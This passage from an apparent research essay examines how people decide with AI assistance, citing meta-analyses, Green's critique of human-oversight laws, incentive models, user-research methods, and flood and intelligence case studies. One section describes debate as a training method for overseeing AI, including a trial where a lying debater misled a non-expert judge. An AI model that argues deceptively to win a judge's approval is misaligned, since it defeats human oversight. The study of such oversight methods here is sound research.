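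Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, which was below the AI's own score. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

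In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide almost no evidence either way.

A made-up case shows why the division could work. Suppose a vehicle classifier is confident about 800 of 1,000 pictures and gets 95% of those right, and an analyst gets 80% of the other 200 right. If the software decides the confident cases alone, the total is 760 + 160 = 920 correct answers. If the analyst also reviews those 800 cases, correcting 10 of the 40 errors but changing 30 right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 900. Leaving her out of the confident cases therefore gains 20 correct answers and frees most of her time.

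People who want to keep a person in every decision have three main replies. One is that the data may change. If fog cuts the classifier's accuracy on confident pictures to 70% without lowering its confidence, the total drops to 720 and nobody checks the pictures it got wrong. But an analyst who did check them might not notice the errors. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which, across three difficult tasks, people working with AI did no better than AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

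Another reply is that the decision may involve goals the model was not given. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again leaves out other things a judge must weigh, and so does an experiment that scores only the prediction. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that the judge will make up for the omission. He cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

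The remaining reply is that a person must be accountable for the decision. The law may require a person to decide, or a community may refuse to let software do it. AI alone is then not an option, so the relevant comparison is between people with and without the tool, and the 2024 meta-analysis found a clear benefit from having it. Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in the role, but it does not show that the person will decide well.

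Selective automation also leaves developers with much to learn about people. The developer has to choose a confidence threshold, and the best one depends on how well people handle the cases below it, because referring a case to the analyst doesn't help if she struggles with the same pictures as the classifier. Measuring her accuracy before automation may not be enough, because automation can affect it. Green cites a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to decline.

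### Whether better models would be enough

An engineer might accept that decisions matter and still expect technical progress to improve them. Many of the tools that disappointed researchers were poor. Heatmaps sometimes bore little relation to what the network had computed, and confidence scores were often far too high. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did much better on law-school questions than students who saw only its answers.

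A newer meta-analysis gives this view some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. In 2024 they had found no significant effect of explanations, but in the newer studies people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. Better explanations could account for this change, although studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

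But the gap between the combination and the better partner remained, even though the models improved greatly between the two sets of studies. The gap was −0.35 among the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, compared with −0.23 in the earlier analysis. The tasks and participants differ too much to say that it grew.

It might also persist because, as models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person has tended to make results worse on such tasks. Better models would then improve decisions mainly by making the person unnecessary, and the engineer would be back to automating the decision. That improvement would not show that the person had learned to use the tool well.

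The most direct evidence comes from comparisons that hold the model's accuracy fixed. The AI that was right on 73% of hotel reviews and 73% of bird pictures contributed to a poor result in one task and a very good one in the other. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a drawn path helped people, but a written list of the same moves did not. A technical test of the model would have shown neither difference. The engineer's objection would hold completely only if the model made no mistakes that a person had to catch.

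### Small studies and fast-moving models

The research on people also has weaknesses. In the 2024 meta-analysis, nearly all the variation between results (*I*² = 97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or command post. The task, the data and the relative ability of person and AI explained some of the variation, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that much of it remains unexplained.

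In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants. Studies of such people may therefore underestimate how much a tool would help professionals, though the analysis does not show that expertise caused the difference.

Many experiments also gave participants little chance to do well. Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Lai and colleagues in which only six of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions told participants the outcomes. They also cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that in some experiments even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the right answer from the information on the screen. Failing under those conditions does not show that a participant is biased. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with case-by-case data and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI if they received informative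 signals about it.

These are mostly faults in how researchers have studied people, and careful experimenters can correct them. But they rule out an ambitious reading of the third premise. An engineer can find out what happens with her display, her users and their task, but she cannot yet look up a general law for which display will make people rely on a system appropriately.

That takes time, and the model may change before she finishes. The 2024 meta-analysis covered experiments published up to June 2023 but did not appear in a journal until December 2024. To shorten the delay, the 2026 version uses AI agents to search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and repeat the process on a schedule. But the system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so somebody must still run each experiment and get it through review. The automation may also introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues personally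 checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they call for larger independent audits.

Some findings nevertheless seem to hold even as newer models replace the ones studied. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, and one covers mainly older AI and the other generative AI, yet both found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. How people respond to deadlines, effort and blame probably changes slowly, but a measurement of how far users overestimate one chatbot's accuracy may be out of date within months.

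### Irving and Askell's case for starting early

One way to deal with fast-changing models is to study people before the models exist. Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were concerned with how developers train AI systems, not how people use finished ones. Developers ask people which of a system's outputs are better and train it on the answers, so mistakes in human judgement can become part of the system. Automating the final decision does not avoid this problem, because human judgement has already shaped the system that makes it.

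Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method works only if the most convincing argument is usually the true one, and that depends on the judge. Irving and Askell thought that debate might help good judges reach better answers than they could alone, but might amplify the biases of weak judges.

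In 2019, AI systems could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using people as debaters. In one informal trial, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and one of them lied. The judge, who was not an expert, misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest expert did not notice the misunderstanding, so did not correct it. In a second debate, on a different question, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but they revealed a possible flaw in the procedure without using any AI.

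Irving and Askell acknowledged that an expert may be a clumsy liar, so honesty might win against people but lose against a capable AI. They argued that the results would still be partly useful whatever training method developers adopted, because "The algorithms may change; humans will not."

When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers, but such jobs were slow to appear. A computational cognitive scientist later argued in a forum post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, that readers had taken the paper's title too broadly. By the post's estimate, there were perhaps zero to two openings a year, and they suited people who could run large experiments, write code and work with machine learning researchers, which left little for an anthropologist or economist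 without those skills.

Researchers ran the experiments once models could argue. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with advice from a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser than with debate. This matters outside training too, because a decision maker usually sees one system's answer and no opposing argument.

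In 2025, a fund connected with the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving is chief scientist, also awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and cognitive scientists were among those eligible. Psychologists at Harvard, Edinburgh and Oxford contributed to *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, written with researchers at the institute. But *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, still describes the human judgements behind AI training as "strikingly under-examined". The collaboration Irving called for in 2019 now exists, but he and his co-authors evidently think most of the work remains to be done.

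### Simulated participants

Irving and Askell used people in place of AI systems. A developer might instead use language models in place of human users, which could shorten a study from months to hours.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed results ranging from significant gains to declines, and in most settings they did not improve as people had. A developer who tested debate only on those models could have abandoned a procedure that helps people.

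The models' task was to judge well, not to imitate a human judge, so this is indirect evidence about how well models can simulate people. A model trained on records of human decisions might do better. The developer would still need human results to check it against, and there may be none for a new display or an unusual profession. Simulated users are safer for finding confusing instructions and broken screens before testing with real participants than for predicting how much a commander will trust a forecast.

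### When the institution is at fault

Green's objection is that the user may be the wrong thing to fix, whereas the earlier objections concern what researchers can learn about the user. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some let officials overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands the system and considers other evidence.

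Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled risk-assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools had recommended for release. Instructing people to defer less to these tools might have improved the police's decisions but worsened the judges' decisions.

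He also argues that the policies make bad tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official, who did not choose the tool and may have little power to change how the agency uses it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a tool has no purpose if it may only support decisions a judge would have made anyway, because it cannot improve them.

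Incentives can produce poor oversight even when the official understands the system perfectly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. Working it out takes effort. If she wants the best return, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

Pr(AI is right) ≥ Pr(she is right) − *effort* ÷ (*reward* + *penalty*)

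Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of answering is worth 1 penny to her. The last term is then 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least about 63% likely to be right. A clearer confidence display would not change her mind, because she already knows the AI is less accurate than she is.

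Blame can make this much worse. Suppose she loses 6 pence if she overrules the AI and is wrong, but nothing if she follows it and is wrong. Working out her own answer is now worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 2.6 pence on average, so she should accept any AI answer with more than a 43% chance of being right. An official who would face an inquiry for ignoring the software, but not for following it, is in much the same position. A heavy caseload makes it harder for her to work out her own answer, which gives her even more reason to accept the AI's.

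Holstein and colleagues tested whether different pay schemes would help. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, with the AI's answer and confidence on the screen. Participants could accept the AI's answer or classify the picture themselves. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout.

| Pay for each picture | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where people are stronger | Pictures completed |
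|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p if correct | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p if correct, plus 3p for solving it | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p if correct, plus 6p for solving it when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The AI and its confidence display stayed the same throughout, so the large changes in reliance came from the pay. This strongly supports the claim that technical quality does not determine what people do. The flat bonus also encouraged cheating. Some participants wrote that they chose to solve pictures on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the extra money. The targeted bonus increased mental effort, and people completed fewer pictures.

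It is much less certain whether either bonus affected accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences as highly significant, but the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5, far below the 2 or so needed for significance. They report 5.04, probably because their weighting of the data makes the sample seem larger than it was. By the same calculation, even the gain on pictures where people are stronger is not significant.

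The institutional objection holds that interface design is insufficient and that research on users could become an excuse for flawed tools. An agency might answer critics of such a tool by citing a study in which officials found it clear and easy to use, much as agencies now cite officials' right to overrule a tool.

Design can still help despite this objection. Effort is one of the terms in the model by Holstein and colleagues, and a display that makes an answer quicker to check reduces it. Green's own remedy also depends on research about people. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence from researchers that the proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. His critique also calls for researchers who study pay, workload, law and organisations, and all the researchers must be free to conclude that the agency should not use the tool.

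### Which premises survive

All four premises survive in some form, but some are much weaker than they first appear:

1. A tool must change the right decisions wherever a person makes the decision or can overrule it. Where software decides some cases alone, this applies to the cases it refers, and somebody must still decide which those are.
2. Technical quality is not enough as long as the system makes mistakes that a person is supposed to catch. This is the best-supported premise.
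3. Researchers can find out what else matters for a particular task and group of users, provided that they study the workplace as well as the screen. They have found few rules that hold everywhere.
4. Some findings about people last longer than the models in the experiments. There is little evidence so far that they reach engineers in time to change what the engineers build.

Even the original premises would not quite prove the conclusion. They show that technical researchers need certain knowledge, which they could in principle get by reading published studies or learning to run experiments themselves. Reading is a poor substitute when results vary so much between tasks. Learning the methods is more realistic, and the forum post describes the ideal recruit as one person with both technical and human-science skills.

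A team therefore needs more outside help the more its users' work differs from its own. Engineers who build a debugging tool for other engineers know the task, the time pressure and the consequences of a mistake from their own work. Engineers who build a vehicle classifier for a coalition analyst may know none of these, nor whether her commander will blame her for overruling the classifier.

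## Methods for studying a decision and testing a tool on it

A team that does not know its users' work can study it before choosing an explanation or an uncertainty display. For example, the flood official has to decide whether to evacuate a riverside district, and an AI forecast is one of her sources. Psychologists and human factors specialists would start by studying when she must decide, what she can do, and what she relies on now, whereas engineers might start with how the forecast should look on a screen.

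### Interviews about hard cases

The critical decision method is an interview about a difficult event in someone's past. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe how researchers developed it with fire commanders and then used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and others. It has four stages:

1. The interviewer and the expert choose a recent case that someone less experienced might have handled badly.
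2. The expert tells the story with few interruptions.
3. Together they build a timeline of events and of the information available at each point, often with a map.
4. The interviewer goes back over the moments when the expert's understanding changed or another choice was possible.

Interviewers ask what the expert noticed at each of those moments, what earlier case it brought to mind, what information was missing, and what might have happened otherwise. An incident log would probably show that one fire commander ordered a crowd back, but not that he did so because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

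The flood official might say in an interview that she worries less about the river's peak than about the only road out, which floods before the houses do. The technical team would then need to predict when the road will close, because a better explanation of the peak forecast would not help her much.

In Klein and MacGregor's account, experts under time pressure often consider options one at a time instead of comparing them. A commander rescuing an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the usual harness, saw that it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment and settled on a ladder belt. Someone who works this way may benefit more from a warning about the plan she is already considering than from a ranked list of plans. Klein and MacGregor note, however, that deciding this way does not guarantee the best result, so engineers should not build a habit into software just because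 experts have it.

Interviews also miss routine work, because people seldom mention what they do automatically. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how hospital trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, therefore used the critical decision method for unusual cases and cognitive task analysis for ordinary ones. Cognitive task analysis breaks a job into steps and identifies the knowledge each step needs. Observation can also reveal things people don't think to mention. A social scientist who spends a night in the emergency office might find that the official hears the forecast by phone and never sees the screen. Yet a review of health research, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, counted 73 uses of interviews, 27 of observation and 10 of think-aloud exercises.

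Researchers can also compare people with different experience. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease Clinical Decision Support System* reports interviews with heart specialists and emergency doctors about treating children with congenital heart disease. A cue that specialists use and emergency doctors overlook is a good candidate for the display.

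This stage should give the engineers a list of the decisions, deadlines, available actions and consequences of each mistake. The consequences matter because, as *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding* points out, officials often have to turn a probability into a yes-or-no order and may have to set the threshold themselves. Once the engineers know that an official's threshold is 10%, for example, they can concentrate on making the tool accurate around that figure.

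### The questions users ask

HCI specialists can turn users' needs into technical requirements by collecting their questions about the system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, began with the questions that existing explanation algorithms could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users ask. They sorted the questions into nine categories:

- what data the model learned from
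- what its output means
- how well it performs
- how it works overall
- why it gave this output
- why it did not give another
- what would happen if the input changed
- what change would produce a different output
- what changes would leave the output the same

Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted these categories. Practitioners reported that needs varied with the user, the stage of use and the time available, among other things. For example, the official may ask whether the flood tool was trained on data from rivers like hers when it first arrives, but at one in the morning she may only want to know how long she can wait.

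*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step process based on users' questions about an AI system. Designers first collect the questions from users, then group them and choose which to prioritize. Next, designers and engineers match the priority questions to algorithms. Finally, they build and revise a design, preferably with users' help.

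The paper describes a team building a system to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to lower the risk, five about the training data, and four about performance. The performance questions were about limitations, such as which patients the system might work worse for, and none mentioned a standard accuracy measure. The engineers doubted that general descriptions of these limitations would be reliable or useful, so the team decided to show uncertainty with each prediction.

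The questions also led the engineers to change an algorithm. The first design listed the features whose removal would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, but some, such as a past emergency visit, could not be changed. One participant had said that advice must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers constrained the algorithm to leave out these features, and the team linked others, such as smoking, to support programmes.

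Even the revised list shows changes that lower the model's prediction, and only medical evidence can show whether they would lower the patient's actual risk. The paper does not report whether clinicians made better decisions with the system, and it leaves out the last round of user research for commercial reasons.

The clinicians had to imagine the system they were asking about. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports that when researchers tried the question bank with people who were using an AI system, they repeatedly found needs the bank did not cover. A team should therefore collect questions again once users have something to try.

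### Who reads the output and who decides

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system. The table applies them to the flood case.

| Role | In the flood case | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The engineers and their company | To find the causes of errors |
| Operator | The duty forecaster who runs the tool | To check the inputs and answer the official's questions |
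| Executor | The official | To make a good decision in time |
| Decision-subject | Residents of the district | To know why they must leave, or why nobody warned them |
| Data-subject | Nobody, if the tool learned only from river and weather records | – |
| Examiner | A later public inquiry | A record of what the tool displayed and when |

The difference between the operator (the forecaster) and the executor (the official) is easy to overlook. If the forecaster reads "35% chance, unfamiliar conditions" and tells the official that the road will "probably stay open", the official never receives the estimate or the warning about unfamiliar conditions. The team would therefore need to test what the forecaster says on the phone as well as what the screen shows.

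A list of roles is only a starting point. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such schemes are too coarse and static, and that they confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor, for instance, may want as much detail as an engineer without having an engineer's training. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a doctor or a patient is the executor of a treatment decision. In a small emergency agency, the official may have to run the tool herself at night. Social scientists can find out who does each task, and engineers can then write separate requirements for each one.

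### A shared brief

The team now has findings from several disciplines, each with its own vocabulary. In their paper on rapid trust calibration, Tomsett and colleagues suggest organising such work around a set of questions about communication, as a common reference for AI and HCI researchers. Lasswell (1948) proposed five: who says what, in which channel, to whom and with what effect. Braddock (1958) added circumstances and purpose. Tomsett and colleagues replace "channel" with "form".

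Here is a brief for one night in the flood case. The details are invented.

| Question | Answer | Who can help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | An AI forecast, relayed by the duty forecaster | Engineers, social scientists |
| Says what? | The chance that water will close the road by 6 a.m., the main reason, and whether the model has data on similar conditions | Engineers, forecasters |
| In what form? | "35 in 100", the two previous forecasts and one sentence giving the reason | HCI designers, psychologists |
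| To whom? | An official who has handled two floods and has no statistical training | Human factors specialists |
| With what effect? | She orders an evacuation, waits for the next forecast or stands her staff down | Psychologists |
| In what circumstances? | It is 1 a.m., forecasts arrive hourly, an evacuation takes three hours and the phones may fail | Human factors specialists, emergency staff |
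| For what purpose? | To get residents out before the road closes, with few needless evacuations | Officials, residents |

Filling in the table reveals requirements that specialists in any one discipline would have missed. She must decide by 3 a.m., so she will see only two more forecasts. An explanation that takes 20 minutes to generate would take a sixth of her remaining time.

Past floods suggest that the brief should cover a series of forecasts instead of a single one. The early-warning study illustrates its method with 16 forecasts for Germany's Ahr river, issued between 47 hours and 2 hours before the 2021 flood. *Local responses to the threats of dramatic crises* describes the 2023 floods in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, where the alert for the province of Ravenna rose rapidly from ordinary to high. The city of Ravenna stayed on orange while some nearby areas went to red. An official who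 sees a forecast jump, or differ from her neighbour's, needs to know whether the cause is the weather or the model.

These questions cover only messages from the system to the person. The official may know something that is missing from the model's data, such as that workers removed a temporary flood barrier yesterday. Tomsett and colleagues say their long-term aim is two-way communication, so a team could add a line to the brief for information the user can give the system.

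### Prototypes with simulated outputs

Designers can test the brief before the model exists. They might write a set of forecasts for a past flood and reveal them hour by hour while an official decides what to do. Psychologists can check what she thinks "35 in 100" refers to, and human factors specialists can see whether she finds the deadline while answering the phone. While the design is still easy to change, the engineers learn which information she never uses and how quickly the software must respond.

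A designer who invents forecasts for a test may scatter the errors at random, whereas a real model may fail mainly in one kind of weather. Raees and Papangelis warn that experiments with unrealistic AI may not reproduce how a real system and its users behave. Once engineers have a working model, they can replace the invented forecasts with the model's saved forecasts for past cases, including its mistakes.

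### Designing a controlled experiment

An experiment can show whether the display changes decisions for the better. It needs four results on the same cases:

- **The person alone.** Without this result, nobody can tell whether the AI helped at all.
- **The AI alone.** This shows whether people would have done better by always following it.
- **The person with the AI's answer.** This gives the benefit of the advice itself.
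- **The person with the answer and the tool.** The difference between this result and the previous one is the effect of the explanation or uncertainty display.

The AI's own score requires no participants, so the experiment needs three groups of people. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to see the explanation may also be more careful.

Next, researchers have to decide when to show the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Four showed the advice from the start. The counts overlap because some of the four ran more than one study. Asking for a first answer lets researchers see exactly when advice changed someone's mind, but it also changes the task.

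If the finished tool will show its advice immediately, the experiment should do the same for at least one group. Researchers can then measure the effect of wrong advice by comparing that group with people who work alone. If people alone are right on 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and people who see its advice are right on 45% of them, the advice must have misled people in at least 25 of every 100 such cases, although researchers can't tell which ones.

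Researchers often test a tool with a proxy task, an easier substitute for the real decision, such as predicting what the model will say or rating how well one understands it. Proxy tasks are useful for finding confusing displays, but people's success on them may not mean they will make good decisions with the tool, as the apartment-price experiments showed. The final test of the flood tool should require the official to make an evacuation decision by a deadline, and should let her wait for another forecast if she could do so in reality.

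The AI should also make the same kinds of mistakes as it will in use, and about as often. People may learn to distrust it if it is wrong on half the practice cases, but if it is never wrong, researchers cannot tell whether people would catch an error.

Novices are easier to recruit than experts and can find unclear labels and broken screens, but testing with them cannot show whether an official's knowledge of her river helps her spot a bad forecast. A team can use novices to improve the display first and reserve its few experts for the final comparison.

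Besides accuracy, researchers should record how long each decision takes, whether people open the explanation, and how much effort they report. Only five of the 22 studies measured mental demand. For the official, a correct evacuation order at 4 a.m. may still be too late, so the scoring should count it as a failure.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment that looks large may contain few useful cases. Suppose researchers want to know whether an explanation helps people to keep a right answer when the AI gives wrong advice. They hope to raise relative self-reliance from 50% to 65%. The approximate number of relevant trials in each group is

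*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.65. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166

and a slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170.

A trial is relevant only if the person's first answer is right and the AI is wrong. In the earlier hundred-case example, where the AI was right 80% of the time and the person 70%, only 14% of cases were relevant. At those accuracies, each group needs roughly 1,200 trials to get about 170 relevant ones (170 ÷ 0.14), which takes 41 people answering 30 questions each.

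Even 41 is too few, because answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Someone who ignores advice once will probably ignore it again, so four relevant answers from her provide less information than one answer from each of four people. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of relevant answers per person, and *ρ* measures how similar one person's answers are. With 30 questions, *m* is 30 × 0.14 = 4.2. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.64, and each group needs about 67 people. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 60%, would require about 152 people per group.

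The studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 participants, though the numbers varied widely. That could be enough to detect the larger improvement, but few hospitals or emergency agencies could supply that many experts. The 28 experts in the pathology study made 560 assessments with AI, but only about 78 would count at the accuracies assumed here.

Researchers need fewer participants if they include more cases where the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on half the cases, 35% of trials are relevant and each group needs about 490 participants. But participants would then see an AI that is wrong more often than the real one, and might become more suspicious of it. Researchers can also have each expert use both displays on different cases, in random order. This removes much of the variation between people, although what they learn from one display may affect how they use the other.

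### The best result the display could support

If the experiment finds no benefit, either the display contained nothing that could improve the decision, or people failed to use useful information that it did contain. Researchers can tell which by calculating how well an ideal decision maker would do with the same information, as Guo and colleagues did.

They need past cases with known outcomes. They sort the cases by what the display showed, find the best choice for each group, and add up the results. They then repeat the calculation without the new information:

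*value of the information* = *lowest cost without it* − *lowest cost with it*

Suppose the official's region has had 100 flood warnings, 20 of which led to floods. An evacuation costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss, while a flood without an evacuation costs 10. With no forecast, the best policy is to evacuate after every warning, at a cost of 100. The table shows the results if the tool displays a risk level and whether conditions are familiar.

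| Display | Warnings | Floods | Best choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | 18 | Evacuate | 40 |
| Low risk, familiar conditions | 50 | 0 | Stay | 0 |
| Low risk, unfamiliar conditions | 10 | 2 | Evacuate | 10 |

With the note about familiarity, the lowest total cost is 50. Without it, the official would see 60 low-risk warnings, two of them followed by floods. The chance of a flood would be about 3%, below her 10% threshold, so her best choice would be to stay. The two floods would cost 20, bringing the total to 60. The note can therefore save up to 10 units.

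If officials in the experiment do no better with the note than without it, they are failing to use valuable information. Psychologists and designers should find out whether they missed the note, misunderstood it or had no time to use it.

Suppose instead that the low-risk warnings had split into 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar ones, with one flood in each group. The chance of a flood would still be about 3% in both, so the note should never change the decision. Its value would be zero, and no training or redesign could make it useful. The engineers would need a better way to detect unfamiliar conditions. Calculating the note's value first could save the team from running the experiment.

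In this example, the calculation depends on only two floods, which may have fallen into the unfamiliar group by luck. Researchers should choose the best policy on one set of cases, measure its performance on another, and report a range instead of a single figure. The official may also have information that the tool lacks, so researchers should sort the cases by her first judgement as well as by the display. Otherwise the benchmark for ideal performance may be too low, and an official who uses her own knowledge could appear to beat it.

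### Trials in real work and monitoring after release

A team can begin a trial by running the forecast during actual warnings without showing it to officials. The engineers compare the forecast with what the river did and learn how often data arrive late or a sensor fails. Officials can then use the tool in exercises before it affects a real evacuation.

A later trial could give the new display to randomly chosen offices this year and to the rest next year. Researchers should compare offices rather than individual warnings, because warnings from one office share the same staff and often the same storm. Human factors specialists can measure delays and workload. Social scientists can find out whether staff invent shortcuts and whether managers blame them more for overruling the tool than for following it. Engineers might change the display in response to a shortcut, but only the agency can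 change how it assigns blame.

Such a trial will seldom show whether decisions improved. An official who handles 30 warnings a year would see about four cases in which she was right at first and the forecast was wrong, so she would need 40 years to provide 170 such cases. Agencies can pool their records, but they will still need experiments with past floods to measure rare mistakes.

Once the tool is in use, the agency should save each forecast as the official saw it, along with her decision, the time and the outcome. Flood outcomes are fairly easy to obtain, because a sensor can record whether the road flooded even if everyone had left. Outcomes are harder to obtain in other fields. If a judge detains a defendant whom a tool rated dangerous, nobody learns what he would have done if released, so accuracy figures based only on released defendants could be misleading.

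The agency should review a random sample of decisions, including those where the official followed the forecast. Complaints and incident reports mostly concern visible failures, so they may miss cases where an official followed a wrong forecast and was lucky. Engineers can watch for changes in the incoming data, while human factors specialists watch for changes in how quickly and often officials accept the forecast. A rise in acceptance could mean that the forecast has improved or that officials have stopped checking it, and reviewers can tell which only by examining the sampled cases.

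The team needs to retest the tool after a software update. To do this, the team can keep a fixed set of past floods and run every version on it before release. If the new version fails on a flood that the old one predicted correctly, the engineers can fix the error or tell officials about it before the next storm.

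## Collaborations in intelligence, medicine and public services

Real collaborations rarely include every step that the imaginary flood team took. Some researchers interview users but have no working model to improve, and others design a display but never test it on a decision.

### AI findings for senior officials

In 2004, an official review led by Lord Butler found that key British assessments before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. British analysts now use standard terms for probability and a separate rating of confidence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's security centre to study how analysts should convey findings that come partly from AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues,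 2024) reports the results. Its four authors include a computer scientist and a diplomat.

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security for 16 senior officials, who discussed invented outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

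The officials questioned the AI findings much more closely than they usually question other sources. They were more confident that AI could detect an event than that it could work out the cause. They would let an AI finding start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to support the output.

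Participants disagreed about how much technical detail they needed. A few asked how engineers had trained and evaluated the model, while one official admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they could not decide. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. More detail could therefore harm a group decision even if every figure is correct, because fewer people would contribute.

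Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers, with a main assessment that everyone can read and a technical annex available on request. To write the main assessment, the analyst first reduces error rates, training data details and similar facts to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She then combines these into one confidence rating, which helps her choose the standard terms.

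This spares the official a lot of statistics but removes information. Suppose one classifier has been right in 75% of cases in every past operation, while another's accuracy has ranged from 50% to 98%. Both might receive a "moderate" rating. An official can expect about one error in four from the first, but before relying on the second she should ask whether today's operation resembles those where it did well or those where it did badly. The rating doesn't show her that the second classifier's accuracy varies.

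The exercise examined what made officials feel confident. The AI's outputs were invented, so there was no right answer to compare with the officials' decisions, and the study cannot show whether they trusted the AI too much or too little. The officials also knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful.

The recommendations include training, an accreditation scheme for AI systems and short expert briefings before important decisions. Hughes and colleagues expect that officials may eventually stop needing the briefings as they become more comfortable with AI, but officials' comfort with AI is poor evidence that their trust matches its reliability.

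The study left out tactical decisions, intelligence from allies and deliberate attacks on AI systems. The coalition analyst faces all three, so the study's advice may not suit her.

### Interviews while engineers build the system

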